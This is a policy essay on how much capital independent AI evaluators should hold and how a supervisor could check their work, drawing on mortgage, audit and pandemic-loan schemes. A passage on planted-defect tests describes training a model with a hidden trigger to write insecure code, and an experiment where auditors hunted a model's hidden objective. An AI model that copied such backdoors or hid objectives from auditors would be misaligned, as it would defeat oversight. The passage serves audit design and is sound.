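A multifamily lender with a credit rating of AA or better needs only a quarter of the usual net worth, and so does a subsidiary of a company with that rating if the parent fully guarantees its obligations. A similar rule for AI evaluators would let a subsidiary like Faculty hold much less capital than METR for the same work if its parent qualified. This is sensible if the capital is meant to pay claims, because the parent can pay them, but less so for a forfeitable deposit, because a penalty that would ruin a small firm may have little effect on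 a large group.

#### Applying the formula to an evaluator

A lender's volume can be measured by its loan balances, but it isn't obvious what an evaluator's volume would be. Its fees are easy to measure but are a poor guide to the possible harm. An evaluator might charge the same to test a customer service bot as to test a model that could help someone build a weapon.

The formula could instead be applied to possible claims. The ten certificates from the earlier example could produce $500 million of claims in total. Fannie Mae's formula would require $7.5 million for a loan portfolio of that size, which is less than the $10 million of claims the evaluator would face in an average year. The formula's percentages assume that few loans default and that the lender can sell the building when one does. If the invented numbers for AI are anywhere near right, using the formula without changing its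 percentages would produce a requirement that looked adequate but covered only a small fraction of the possible claims.

### Full cover is out of reach

The methods give very different answers, even for small examples:

| Purpose and assumptions | Amount | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work on one assessment, claims only | $83.3 million | 8.3% |
| Careful work on one assessment, 20% checked | $4.8 million | 0.5% |
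| Careful work on ten assessments, 20% checked | $12 million | 1.2% |
| Claims on ten certificates, independent | $100 million | 10% |
| Claims on ten certificates, one shared flaw | $500 million | 50% |
| Fannie Mae's formula on the same ten certificates | $7.5 million | 0.75% |

Specialist evaluators have budgets closer to the smaller amounts. METR announced in 2024 that it would receive about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. A $12 million deposit would have taken most of that. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a fund of about $10 million to $50 million that would pay many evaluators to assess general-purpose AI. An evaluator could perhaps raise $5 million with help from a donor or a bank, but $100 million is more than that entire fund.

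The last column uses $1 billion because that is the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic property damage. This is a minimum, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office gives no upper limit. A single incident could cost $20 billion, and an evaluator with several clients could face more than one.

Even if an evaluator could raise $1 billion, holding it would be expensive. Suppose investors want a return five percentage points higher than the reserve earns in government bonds. The evaluator would need an extra $50 million a year to pay them, or $5 million per assessment if it did ten a year. With a $12 million deposit, the cost would be $60,000 per assessment. Developers would pay the difference in fees, and probably only a few very large firms could offer the service.

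Insurance can spread the cost, but someone still has to hold the capital. An insurer that covered several evaluators would need enough capital to survive if they all missed the same flaw.

Much of this money would also go unused because of the FRONTIER Act's immunity for IVOs. If Congress wants evaluators to hold money to cover catastrophes, it has to change the immunity first.

### A capped first layer

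A more realistic rule would require evaluators to cover a fixed amount of loss and leave the rest to the developer, its insurers or a government backstop. Suppose an evaluator that does ten assessments a year puts down a $12 million deposit, which it loses if a check finds that it skimped. It also buys $50 million of insurance against claims over careless work, with a $1 million excess.

If the evaluator carelessly lets a model break into a company's network during a test and the damage is $3 million, the evaluator pays $1 million and its insurer pays $2 million. If a careless verdict causes $40 million of damage, the evaluator pays $1 million and the insurer pays $39 million. In both cases the victim recovers everything and the evaluator stays in business. In a $1 billion catastrophe, assuming the law allowed a claim, the evaluator and its insurer would pay $51 million, and someone else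 would bear the remaining $949 million.

That is poor cover for a catastrophe, but the layer is still useful. It pays in full for accidents during tests and other modest losses, which an evaluator may well cause more often than catastrophes. The deposit makes careful work worthwhile, however large the possible disaster. The requirement also keeps out some of the weakest firms, since a firm that can't raise even this much is likely to fail partway through an assessment.

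The deposit and the claims money should be separate, so that early claims can't use up what the evaluator stands to forfeit. An evaluator that forfeits its deposit should have to replace it before taking new work. The regulator might also set aside a small amount to pay a substitute evaluator, say $2 million if redoing an unfinished assessment costs that much.

The law can cap the backing an evaluator must hold without capping its liability. Suppose it requires a deposit and insurance totaling $62 million but lets victims sue for everything they lost. An accounting firm with $500 million in assets would have its own money at risk above that amount, while a small evaluator would go bankrupt. Capping liability too would treat the two more equally and make insurance easier to price. But it would take money from victims who had a solvent evaluator to sue, so I would cap liability only if the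 developer or a public fund had to pay the difference.

The most serious objection to requiring only a small layer of capital is that it could make people think the evaluator's certificate carries a guarantee that it doesn't. A notice that an IVO is "fully bonded" would mean little if the bond covered 1% of a possible loss. The certificate should state, next to the verdict, how much backing there is and what it covers.

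The requirement for even this layer could be too high. The restricted reserve that Fannie Mae requires may already be generous for mortgages, since Walker & Dunlop wrote in 2018 that it had never had to use any of its own. An unused reserve may still be useful, because a lender may be careful partly to avoid losing it. But a non-profit evaluator can't spend the money it holds in reserve on tests.

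### The numbers that nobody has

Most of the inputs to these calculations are unknown. Nobody yet knows what share of advanced AI systems have a serious defect that a good evaluator could find, partly because evaluators don't agree on what counts as serious. It is also unclear how often evaluators miss such defects, since a developer may discover a missed one and fix it without telling outsiders.

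The chance that a miss leads to a paid claim depends on courts that have not yet decided such cases and on a federal bill that may not pass. A claim could range from the cost of cleaning up one company's computers to billions of dollars. The chance of a shared flaw is the hardest number to estimate, because evaluators could fix a flaw they knew about. A small error in that estimate can change the capital requirement by $400 million, as in the earlier comparison of 0.4% and 0.6%.

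Mortgage regulators have much better information about risk than regulators of AI evaluators would. The assets a mortgage insurer must hold depend on each borrower's credit score, and Fannie Mae's *Private Mortgage Insurer Eligibility Requirements Guidance 2026-01* (2026) adds a separate set of factors for loans scored with a newer system, VantageScore 4.0. Nobody has a comparable score for an AI model, and if someone invented one, the next version of the model might make it obsolete.

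Setting the forfeitable deposit requires much less information. With regular checks, the deposit needed for one assessment is roughly the money an evaluator could save by skimping, divided by the chance of being caught by a check. If skimping saves $1 million and the chance of being caught is 20%, the deposit is $5 million, close to the $4.8 million from the full calculation. A regulator can estimate the saving from evaluators' budgets and choose how many assessments to check, but it would still have to learn how often checks detect bad work.

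## How are firms that carry delegated risk supervised?

A guarantor or insurer that lets another firm make decisions for it usually supervises that firm from approval to removal. It limits what the firm may decide alone, reads its reports, inspects some of its files and compares its results with those of similar firms. Most of this would work for AI evaluators, but comparing results probably wouldn't, because serious AI harms are too rare to show which evaluators are careless. A supervisor would therefore have to put most of its effort into checking the evaluators' work.

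### Approval and limits on authority

FHA lets some lenders decide themselves whether a mortgage qualifies for its insurance, an authority called direct endorsement. Before a lender gets this authority, FHA staff review its underwriting (its assessment of the borrower and the property) in test cases it submits.

The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Under Secretary of Commerce judge an applicant mainly by its written plan, but a good plan doesn't show how well the staff will carry it out. Test cases would help here too. An applicant could assess a model that government testers had already examined, and the Under Secretary could compare the results.

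Insurers set tighter limits on what an approved firm may do. A managing general agent approves and issues policies on an insurer's behalf. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are America's state insurance regulators, has written a model law on these agents for states to adopt. The law requires a written contract that sets out which risks the agent may accept, how large a policy it may write and how much business it may do in a year. It also lets a state's commissioner require the agent to have a bond and professional indemnity insurance. Lloyd's coverholders work under similar contracts.

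Kalkar and colleagues propose the same kind of limit for IVOs, so that an IVO qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. They don't suggest a limit on volume, but there is a good case for one. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, the chairman of the US audit regulator cites Marcum, an audit firm that regulators accused of growing faster than its capacity to do the work. An AI evaluator with a few dozen staff could easily do the same if a new law suddenly forced every large developer to hire an evaluator.

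### Reports and file reviews

Under the insurance model law, an agent sends its insurer accounts at least monthly, and the insurer visits the agent at least twice a year to review its underwriting and claims handling. Lloyd's coverholders send regular lists of the policies they have written and the claims on them. The insurers behind a coverholder also send auditors to check a sample of policies against the contract. The lists can show that a coverholder wrote a policy in the wrong country, but an auditor usually has to open the file to learn whether the coverholder asked the customer the right questions.

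FHA lenders also check samples of their own loans. Until June 2026, they had to get a field review, an on-site check of the property valuation, for at least 10% of the loans in these samples. FHA then made field reviews optional, which it expects to save the industry about $3.3 million a year, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. FHA also stopped requiring lenders to search their own loan performance for patterns of rule-breaking. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), HUD, FHA's parent department, argued that reviewing the quality of individual loans is the most direct way to find weak controls. That argument applies even more strongly to AI evaluators, because they have very little performance data to search.

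The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has the most developed system of file review. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to supervise the firms that audit public companies. It annually inspects firms with more than 100 such clients and inspects smaller firms every three years, according to Thomson Reuters. Inspectors choose most files because they look risky and pick a few at random. They record a "Part I.A" deficiency if the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

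Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

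Auditors of brokerage firms do much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, points out that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. This is an advantage when applying the method to AI, because it lets a supervisor penalise bad work that has not yet hurt anyone. The Center also warns that the inspected audits may not represent all of a firm's work. Deficiency rates are therefore better for spotting weak firms than for estimating how many bad audits exist.

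#### Better auditors or a weaker inspector?

The fall in 2025 may partly reflect softer inspection. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the chance that random variation explains the Big Four's improvement at one in 14,000. If the previous trend had continued, their combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The article suggests that the board may have removed some of its staff's findings. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report, and the four firms' reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date.

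This evidence is suggestive at best. The Big Four's rate was also only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters, so a low rate isn't new. EY's explanation is a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Outsiders can't see the drafts, so they can't tell which explanation is right. A supervisor of AI evaluators could avoid this problem by publishing how many of its inspectors' findings it dropped after a challenge, even if it kept the details confidential.

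Logothetis wants to refocus inspections on a firm's system of quality control, with individual files as supporting evidence. He argues that a supervisor can learn little about how the whole firm works from a handful of files. This is reasonable for a firm with thousands of audits. But if an AI evaluator has ten clients, a supervisor could read every file and would learn more from them than from a manual on how the evaluator supervises its staff.

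### Comparing a firm with its peers

Mortgages fail often enough for FHA to judge lenders partly by results. Its Credit Watch programme divides the share of a lender's recent loans that have gone badly wrong by the share for all FHA loans in the same area. A loan counts if it is seriously delinquent or has led to an insurance claim. In the example in HUD's *Single Family Neighborhood Watch* (2024), the lender's share is 1.47% and the area's is 2.33%:

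1.47 ÷ 2.33 = 0.63, or 63%.

This lender's rate of bad loans is less than two-thirds of the rate for its area. Another lender in the area with a rate of 5% would have a ratio of 215%. HUD runs the comparison every quarter on loans from the latest 24 months. It can end a lender's authority in an area if the ratio is above 200% and the lender's rate is also above the national rate.

Comparing a lender with others in its area is meant to separate bad lending from bad luck. If a factory closes and its workers stop paying their mortgages, every local lender's default rate should rise. When commenters objected that a local downturn or fraud scheme could unfairly penalise a national lender, HUD (2006) replied that the programme looks at performance within each field office's area. This answers the objection well for a downturn, but less well for a fraud that targets one lender.

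The ratio is also unreliable for small lenders. If a lender is exactly as careful as its neighbours, each of its loans has a 2.33% chance of going bad. With 1,000 loans, it would almost never cross the 200% line by chance, but with only 50, it would do so about one time in nine, because three bad loans are enough.

Changes in definitions can also distort the ratio. According to the Center for Responsible Lending, a rule about trial payment plans for struggling borrowers raised FHA's reported rate of serious delinquency by 1.53 percentage points, though the loans had barely changed. If a similar change added 1.53 points to every lender's rate, the bad lender in the example would go from 5% to 6.53% and the area from 2.33% to 3.86%. The ratio would fall from 215% to 169%, and the lender would no longer meet the trigger even though it hadn't improved.

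Lenders can also manipulate the numbers. HUD's inspector general found that Credit Watch effectively identified branches with high default rates, but that one lender had closed a branch approaching 200% and opened another in the same area. The inspector general found no sign that this was common. An AI evaluator could likewise close and reopen under a new name, so its record should follow its owners and senior staff.

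For these reasons, a bad ratio is often more useful for deciding which firms to investigate than as proof of bad work. The Small Business Administration, which guarantees part of many bank loans to small firms, rates each lender's risk from 1 to 5, based largely on how its loans perform, and uses the ratings to help decide which lenders to review closely. HUD's inspector general similarly chose 15 lenders for a review of their underwriting because their ratios were above 200% (HUD OIG, 2011).

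### Payment, suspension and removal

A mortgage buyer or guarantor that finds a serious fault in a loan file can often make the lender cover the loss. Suppose a lender overstated a borrower's income on a $400,000 loan, and the house is now worth $300,000. If the lender has to buy the loan back at full price, it loses about $100,000. FHA can get a similar result by having the lender agree to reimburse FHA's loss. Both remedies depend on a fault in the lender's work, so a lender that followed the rules doesn't pay just because the borrower lost a job.

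For an evaluator, the closest equivalents to buying back a loan are having to repeat faulty work at its own expense, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, and forfeiting part of its deposit.

Credit Watch shows how a regulator can remove a firm's authority without destroying the firm. HUD sends the lender a notice, and the lender has 30 days to request a meeting to explain its results. If it doesn't request one, it loses its authority in the area 60 days after the date of the notice. It can keep underwriting elsewhere and may regain its authority after at least six months. HUD has used this power, announcing in August 2010 that it had terminated the approvals of 28 lenders, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHA Briefs* (2010).

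HUD also tightened the trigger gradually, lowering it from 300% to 200% between September 2002 and June 2003, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Forward on reverse*. Under the 2006 version of the rule, a lender was on watch once its rate passed 150% of the normal rate, Mortgage Daily reports. A supervisor of AI evaluators could also start with a lenient standard while it learns what ordinary work looks like.

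Partial removal would be especially useful in AI evaluation. A government that was reluctant to close one of its few IVOs could stop it from doing biosecurity assessments but let it continue with cyber tests. The design by Kalkar and colleagues also has intermediate steps. After a review, the supervisor would accept the work, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. The IVO would get a deadline to fix minor problems, while serious or repeated ones would stop new assignments and lead to a review of its status.

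### Too few failures to count

An AI version of Credit Watch would need far more assessments than evaluators are likely to do. In the earlier example of a $1 million thorough assessment, basic work led to a paid claim 2% of the time and thorough work 0.8%. After 500 assessments each, a supervisor would expect about ten paid claims against a careless evaluator that did only basic work and four against a careful one that did thorough work. If the supervisor removed every evaluator with eight or more, it would catch nearly four in five of the careless ones and wrongly remove about one in twenty of the careful ones.

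An evaluator that did ten assessments a year would take 50 years to reach 500. By then, its staff, its methods and the models it assesses would have changed many times.

A trigger based on one year's claims would be unfair. If an average evaluator has ten certificates, each with a 2% chance of leading to a claim in a year, it has an 18% chance of at least one claim that year. A single claim would put its claim rate at five times the average, so it would exceed a 200% threshold because of what may have been bad luck.

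AI evaluation also lacks the shared definitions that these older systems depend on. Every FHA lender reports the same kinds of delinquency, and auditors follow published standards for the evidence they need. One AI evaluator might test a model for a day with simple prompts, while another might spend weeks building tools to help the model attack a computer. Their findings would mean different things even if both concluded that the model is safe.

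### Ways to check the work

#### Repeating the tests

For re-performance, the supervisor picks an assessment without warning and gets the version of the model that the evaluator tested, the evaluator's instructions and its raw results. It then reruns the tests and compares its results with the evaluator's. It also checks whether the evaluator's report describes the results fairly.

The results won't match exactly, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a model succeeded at an attack in 2 of the evaluator's 100 attempts and 5 of the supervisor's 100, chance could easily explain the difference. If it succeeded in 20 of the supervisor's, the evaluator would need to explain the difference. Before running the tests, the supervisor should therefore decide how much disagreement it will accept.

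As the earlier calculation showed, repeating one assessment in five can greatly reduce the deposit an evaluator needs. But repeating an assessment mostly catches skipped or sloppy work. If the evaluator's method can't detect a danger, a supervisor that follows the same method will miss it too, so some checks should let a second team choose its own methods.

#### Hiding known defects

The supervisor can also test an evaluator by giving it a system with a defect the supervisor already knows about. For example, engineers could train a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. The evaluator would receive the model as if it were an ordinary job, and would pass the test if it found the behaviour.

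Anthropic researchers tried a version of this in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what it was. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. The experiment suggests that such tests are feasible and that the supervisor should compare an evaluator only with others that had similar access.

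Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take, mixed into routine work where possible so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests. Hiding the tests would be hard in AI evaluation. A team embedded at Anthropic knows which models the company is developing, so the supervisor would need Anthropic's help to disguise an altered model as a real one. The supervisor would also have to make sure that nobody at Anthropic warned the team.

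A few planted defects wouldn't reliably separate careful evaluators from careless ones. If careful evaluators find 80% of such defects and careless ones find half, a test with ten defects and a pass mark of seven would fail 83% of the careless evaluators but also 12% of the careful ones. With 20 defects and a pass mark of 13, it would fail 87% of the careless and only 3% of the careful. Twenty disguised assessments would be expensive, but the supervisor could hide several defects in one system if they didn't interfere with one another. Even 20 is far fewer than the 500 assessments the supervisor would need if it waited for claims instead.

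The main weakness of testing evaluators with planted defects is that the supervisor can plant only the kinds it knows how to make. Evaluators might get very good at finding those and still miss a new kind.

#### Comparing verdicts with later incidents

Of these checks, only later incidents can reveal a danger nobody had thought to test for. To use them fairly, the supervisor needs verdicts specific enough for an incident to disprove, such as "The model can't break into a fully updated office network without human help" rather than "The model is safe."

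A verdict shouldn't count as wrong because the developer later changed the model. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Under this approach, the supervisor would count an incident against the evaluator only if the verdict still applied when the incident happened.

Disasters are rare, but developers probably find smaller problems much more often, for example when a user reports a way around a safeguard. If developers had to report serious defects they found after an evaluator passed a model, the supervisor would have more data and could get it sooner. Developers might be reluctant to admit these defects, so the supervisor might have to keep the reports confidential.

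#### Changing the evaluator

Rotation replaces the evaluator, or the people in charge of its work, after a set period. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years, though the company may keep the same audit firm. European law generally requires large listed companies to change firms as well.

A new evaluator has little reason to hide its predecessor's mistakes, and an evaluator has more reason to be careful if it knows another will soon review the same developer. Rotating evaluators also weakens the developer's threat to take its business elsewhere, since the evaluator will lose the business anyway.

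When a developer rotates evaluators, every new team has to learn how the developer works, which could take months. With only a handful of qualified evaluators, the developer might also alternate between two firms that use nearly identical methods. Rotating the lead staff, and occasionally giving one part of the assessment to a different evaluator, would provide some of the same benefit with less time lost to learning.

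### Powers in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would report on each of the largest developers at least every six months, or more often if it thought the risks required it. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the official copy first. The report would have to describe any limits on the IVO's access, which should help a supervisor decide whether the IVO missed something through carelessness or because the developer withheld it.

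The IVO would also have seven days to submit a supplemental report after deciding that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid or that its recommended fixes were no longer adequate. Because the deadline runs from the IVO's own decision, an IVO that received worrying information could delay the report by putting off that decision. The Under Secretary would therefore have to check when the IVO received the information. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

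Section 5(h) of the U.S. House text contains the most useful power for re-performance. At any time, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", check whether a developer has made recommended fixes or examine a major change in risk. The order could require either the developer to obtain the assessment or an IVO to produce a report. The section doesn't stop the original IVO from checking its own work, so the Under Secretary should order a different IVO to re-check it.

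Two other provisions would help the Under Secretary supervise IVOs. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, and the Under Secretary could compare those incidents with earlier IVO reports. The Under Secretary could also demand an IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials. These would be enough to review the file but perhaps not to repeat the tests, because the bill's record-keeping rule doesn't expressly require anyone to preserve the version of the model that the IVO examined.

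The bill does not provide for planted-defect tests or rotation. The Under Secretary could probably add both through the regulations that set minimum requirements for assessments and govern the oversight of IVOs. Those regulations must also cover when an IVO has to take corrective action and when it loses its licence, so they could include the kind of partial suspension that Credit Watch uses.

### Who would do the checking?

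Kalkar and colleagues want the body that approves and supervises IVOs to do no evaluations itself, because doing them would create a conflict of interest. They would let either a government agency or a private non-profit do the job. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with the government approving its standards.

If a ban on evaluations also stopped the supervisor from repeating tests, the supervisor could read the files itself and choose someone else to repeat the tests. A government laboratory would be the best choice, because an IVO might go easy on a firm that will soon be checking it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, could do this work if it had enough staff.

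The PCAOB says it has more than 500 inspectors, who review over 900 audits a year at 220 to 230 firms, or about 1.8 audits per inspector. Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million (PCAOB, 2025). That is about $400,000 for each audit it reviews, though the budget also pays for writing standards and punishing firms.

If five IVOs each did ten assessments a year, reviewing all 50 files at the PCAOB's rate would take about 28 inspectors. Repeating one assessment in five would take another 20 full-time staff if each of the ten repeats needed six people for four months, as Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI did. Adding people to build planted defects, protect the developers' secrets and handle appeals might bring the total to 60 or 70, less than a tenth of the PCAOB's 817 staff.

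A supervisor would find it harder to recruit qualified staff than to pay them. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and closely connected to the leading AI companies, so a supervisor would compete for staff with both the evaluation firms it oversees and the AI companies those firms evaluate. The law that created the PCAOB lets it pay salaries comparable to the private sector's, and an AI supervisor would need at least the same freedom. It would also need rules to stop its inspectors from reviewing their recent employers.

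AI developers should fund the supervisor, much as public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB. The FRONTIER Act includes a fee for large developers, but it covers only the cost of registering them. Even a compulsory fee wouldn't fully protect the supervisor from politics. The PCAOB's planned fee for 2026 is $306 million, 18% less than the year before, and the board expects to lose 47 staff, according to Accounting Today. It completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than in 2024, as Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports. If the deposit required of an AI evaluator depends on how often the supervisor checks its work, cuts like these should automatically raise the deposit.

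## What does guaranteed lending show about sharing losses?

Governments have delegated lending decisions to private firms for decades, with the lender bearing anywhere from none to about a third of any loss. These programmes offer some of the best evidence on whether evaluators would be more careful if they had to pay for part of the harm. In Britain's pandemic loan schemes, lenders reported far more suspected fraud in the scheme where they bore none of the loss. But that scheme also had weaker checks and smaller borrowers, so the loss share explains only part of the difference. Loss sharing also gives little protection if the firm collapses, as two American firms did.

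### No loss share: the Paycheck Protection Program

In 2020 and 2021, the US Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) provided $793 billion in loans to small businesses through private lenders. The Small Business Administration (SBA) guaranteed every loan in full and forgave it if the borrower spent the money on wages and a few other costs. Lenders could rely on what borrowers certified about their payrolls, so a lender that followed the programme's few rules lost nothing if a borrower lied.

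Lenders earned a fee only if they made the loan. In 2020, the fee on a $20,000 loan was 5%, or $1,000. Congress raised the fee on the smallest loans that December, and a loan of the same size then earned the lender $2,500. CFO Dive puts total fees at $36.2 billion, about 4.6% of the money lent.

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched the loan records for four signs of false applications: unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that conflicted with the borrower's claims to another government programme. They then checked these signs against seven others. About 12% of loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one sign, according to McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*. Among loans from FinTechs, which lend mainly online, the share was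 23%. Suspicious lending by FinTechs in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the programme.

Kruger concludes that a middleman should have some exposure to fraud. That is sensible, but no PPP lender had to share losses, so the study can't show how much difference a loss share would have made. Some lenders must have been worse than others for other reasons.

Reputation may be one reason some lenders had lower rates of suspicious loans. Banking Dive reports that nine of the ten lenders with the highest suspicious rates were FinTechs, but Square and Intuit, which are also technology companies, had some of the lowest. Griffin credits their established reputations and procedures in Financial Advisor's *Fintechs Found to Be Much More Likely to OK Suspicious PPP Loans*. Both companies sell other services to small businesses and could lose those customers in a scandal. This fits DeAngelo's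 argument that future business acts as a bond, although established firms may also have better software for spotting false applications.

Lenders also had different customers. Future Nexus, a FinTech industry outlet, cites Federal Reserve figures showing that over 90% of large banks' PPP lending went to existing clients, compared with 30% for FinTechs. A bank that has handled a firm's payroll for years can easily recognise an invented one. Fraudsters also seem to have told each other where to apply. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024) found in *Is Fraud Contagious?* that fraud spread through social connections and that socially connected areas often used the same FinTech lenders. A lender could therefore have a high rate of suspicious loans partly because word had spread that it was easy to fool.

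The signs aren't proof of fraud either. Future Nexus objects that they reflect only problems in how borrowers reported information. One lender, Capital Plus, complained that the study's first version counted loans it had never made, and said it had declined more than 20% of the loans that the SBA's website listed as approved or funded. Errors like that could change one lender's ranking, but they would have to be much more common among FinTechs than among other lenders to explain the gap in signs between the two groups.

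The fee probably encouraged carelessness as much as the fact that lenders bore none of the losses, because a lender earned nothing if it rejected a suspicious application. The FRONTIER Act would avoid that problem by banning fees that depend on an auditor's findings.

### Full and partial guarantees in Britain

Britain ran lending schemes with and without a loss share at the same time. Under the Bounce Back Loan Scheme, launched in May 2020, a business could borrow up to 25% of its annual turnover, capped at £50,000. The government guaranteed the whole loan, including interest. According to the National Audit Office's *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2021), the scheme aimed to pay most borrowers within 24 to 48 hours. To do this, the government dropped credit and affordability checks and let borrowers certify their own turnover. The senior civil servant responsible for the spending objected,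 and ministers formally ordered the scheme to go ahead.

A lender that followed the rules could claim on the guarantee even if the borrower was a fraudster. The National Audit Office concluded that lenders had little commercial reason to do more than the rules required. Tom Hayhoe, whom the government appointed to investigate pandemic fraud, similarly said in HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025) that the full guarantee "diluted lenders' financial incentive to detect and pursue fraud".

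Lenders could lose the guarantee if they broke the rules. By June 2025, it no longer covered 13,694 Bounce Back loans worth £483 million, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *COVID-19 loan guarantee schemes repayment data* (2025). That is about 1% of the lending, and it includes loans that lenders had entered twice or recorded wrongly. The arrangement resembled a negligence rule with a very low standard of care. An AI evaluator would have the same weak incentive to take care if it could keep its deposit by completing a short checklist.

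The losses so far have been large, but smaller than officials feared. The National Audit Office's *Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2020) warned that the government could lose £15 billion to £26 billion. By September 2025, the government had paid lenders £11.4 billion. Another £1.3 billion of loans were in default or arrears, and £6.9 billion were still being repaid. If every remaining borrower defaulted, the total would be £19.6 billion before any recoveries.

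Estimates of fraud vary more. In March 2021, officials thought 11% of loans, worth £4.9 billion, were fraudulent. Their advisers reduced the figure to 7.5% after looking more closely at the doubtful cases. Hayhoe gives a current estimate of up to £2.8 billion for fraud and error together, though the government's fraud specialists think the true figure is probably higher.

#### A lender's share of 20% or more

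Under the Coronavirus Business Interruption Loan Scheme (CBILS), the government guaranteed 80% of each loan and the lender bore the risk on the rest. A sister scheme for larger companies had the same split. The Recovery Loan Scheme, which opened in April 2021, began with an 80% guarantee, but the government cut it to 70% for loans offered from January 2022.

| Scheme | Lender's share of the loss | Loans on which the government has paid | Payments as a share of money lent | Suspected fraud as a share of money lent |
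|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce Back | None | 25.8% | 24.0% | 4.0% |
| CBILS | 20% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| CBILS for larger companies | 20% | 1.9% | About 1% | None reported |
| Recovery Loan Scheme | 20%, later 30% | 27.1% | 9.7% | 0.8% |

The Recovery Loan figures come from British Business Bank's *RLS (iterations 1 & 2) Performance Data as at 30 June 2026* (2026), and the others come from the Department for Business and Trade's data for June 2025. The payments exclude the lenders' own share of losses, so the unpaid balances in the last three schemes were larger than the payments. For CBILS, £1.03 billion of payments under a guarantee covering 80% implies about £1.29 billion of unpaid loans, or 5% of the money lent.

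The government paid on nearly three times the proportion of loans under Bounce Back as under CBILS, and lenders suspected about 17 times as much fraud for each pound lent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss share, because the schemes also served different borrowers. Most business loans of up to £50,000 went through Bounce Back and larger ones through CBILS, and small firms fail more often. CBILS lenders could also take time to check an applicant's accounts. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2020) describes how the government removed legally required checks for Bounce Back to make the scheme simpler.

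The other rows of the table suggest that the type of borrower matters a great deal. Lenders carried 20% of the loss in both CBILS and the scheme for larger companies, but the proportion of loans on which the government paid out was about five times as high in CBILS.

The Recovery Loan Scheme gives the most reason to doubt that a loss share prevents defaults. Its lenders carried 20% or 30% of the loss, but the government has paid out on a slightly larger share of its loans than of Bounce Back loans. The loans in the two sets of figures are about the same age, so loan age doesn't explain the difference. However, Bounce Back borrowers could extend their loans or pause repayments, and more than a third did, which may have delayed or prevented some defaults.

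Lenders in the Recovery scheme also had very different results despite carrying similar shares of the loss. The government has paid on 42% of loans from Nucleus but 12% of those from Close Brothers. It has paid on 32% of Funding Circle's loans, which make up 45% of all loans in the scheme, and on about 23% of the other lenders' loans. The lenders may have had different kinds of customers, so these figures don't show which lender was most careful.

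The Future Fund, which lent directly to young companies, required private investors to put in at least as much as the government. About 26% of its lending is in default, a rate similar to Bounce Back's. Start-ups often fail even when sensible investors have put their own money into them.

Lenders suspect fraud in 0.8% of Recovery lending by value, a fifth of the Bounce Back rate, even though borrowers in the two schemes defaulted about equally often. A lender with some of its own money at risk may be good at rejecting invented businesses but unable to predict which real ones will fail. Making an evaluator share losses might similarly deter it from skipping tests but do little to help it find defects that nobody knows how to test for. This conclusion is tentative because Recovery lenders could also do more checks than Bounce Back lenders, and each lender decides for itself when to report a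 suspicion.

#### What a small share could have changed

The average Bounce Back loan was about £31,000. Suppose a proper check on a £30,000 loan cost £300 and reduced the chance of a total loss from 25% to 15%. The check would save £3,000 on average, ten times its cost. A lender that bore none of the loss would save nothing by doing the check, and one that bore 5% would save only £150, so both would skip it. The lender would need to bear at least 10% of the loss for the check to cover its cost.

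These numbers are invented, but they show why a symbolic share may achieve nothing.

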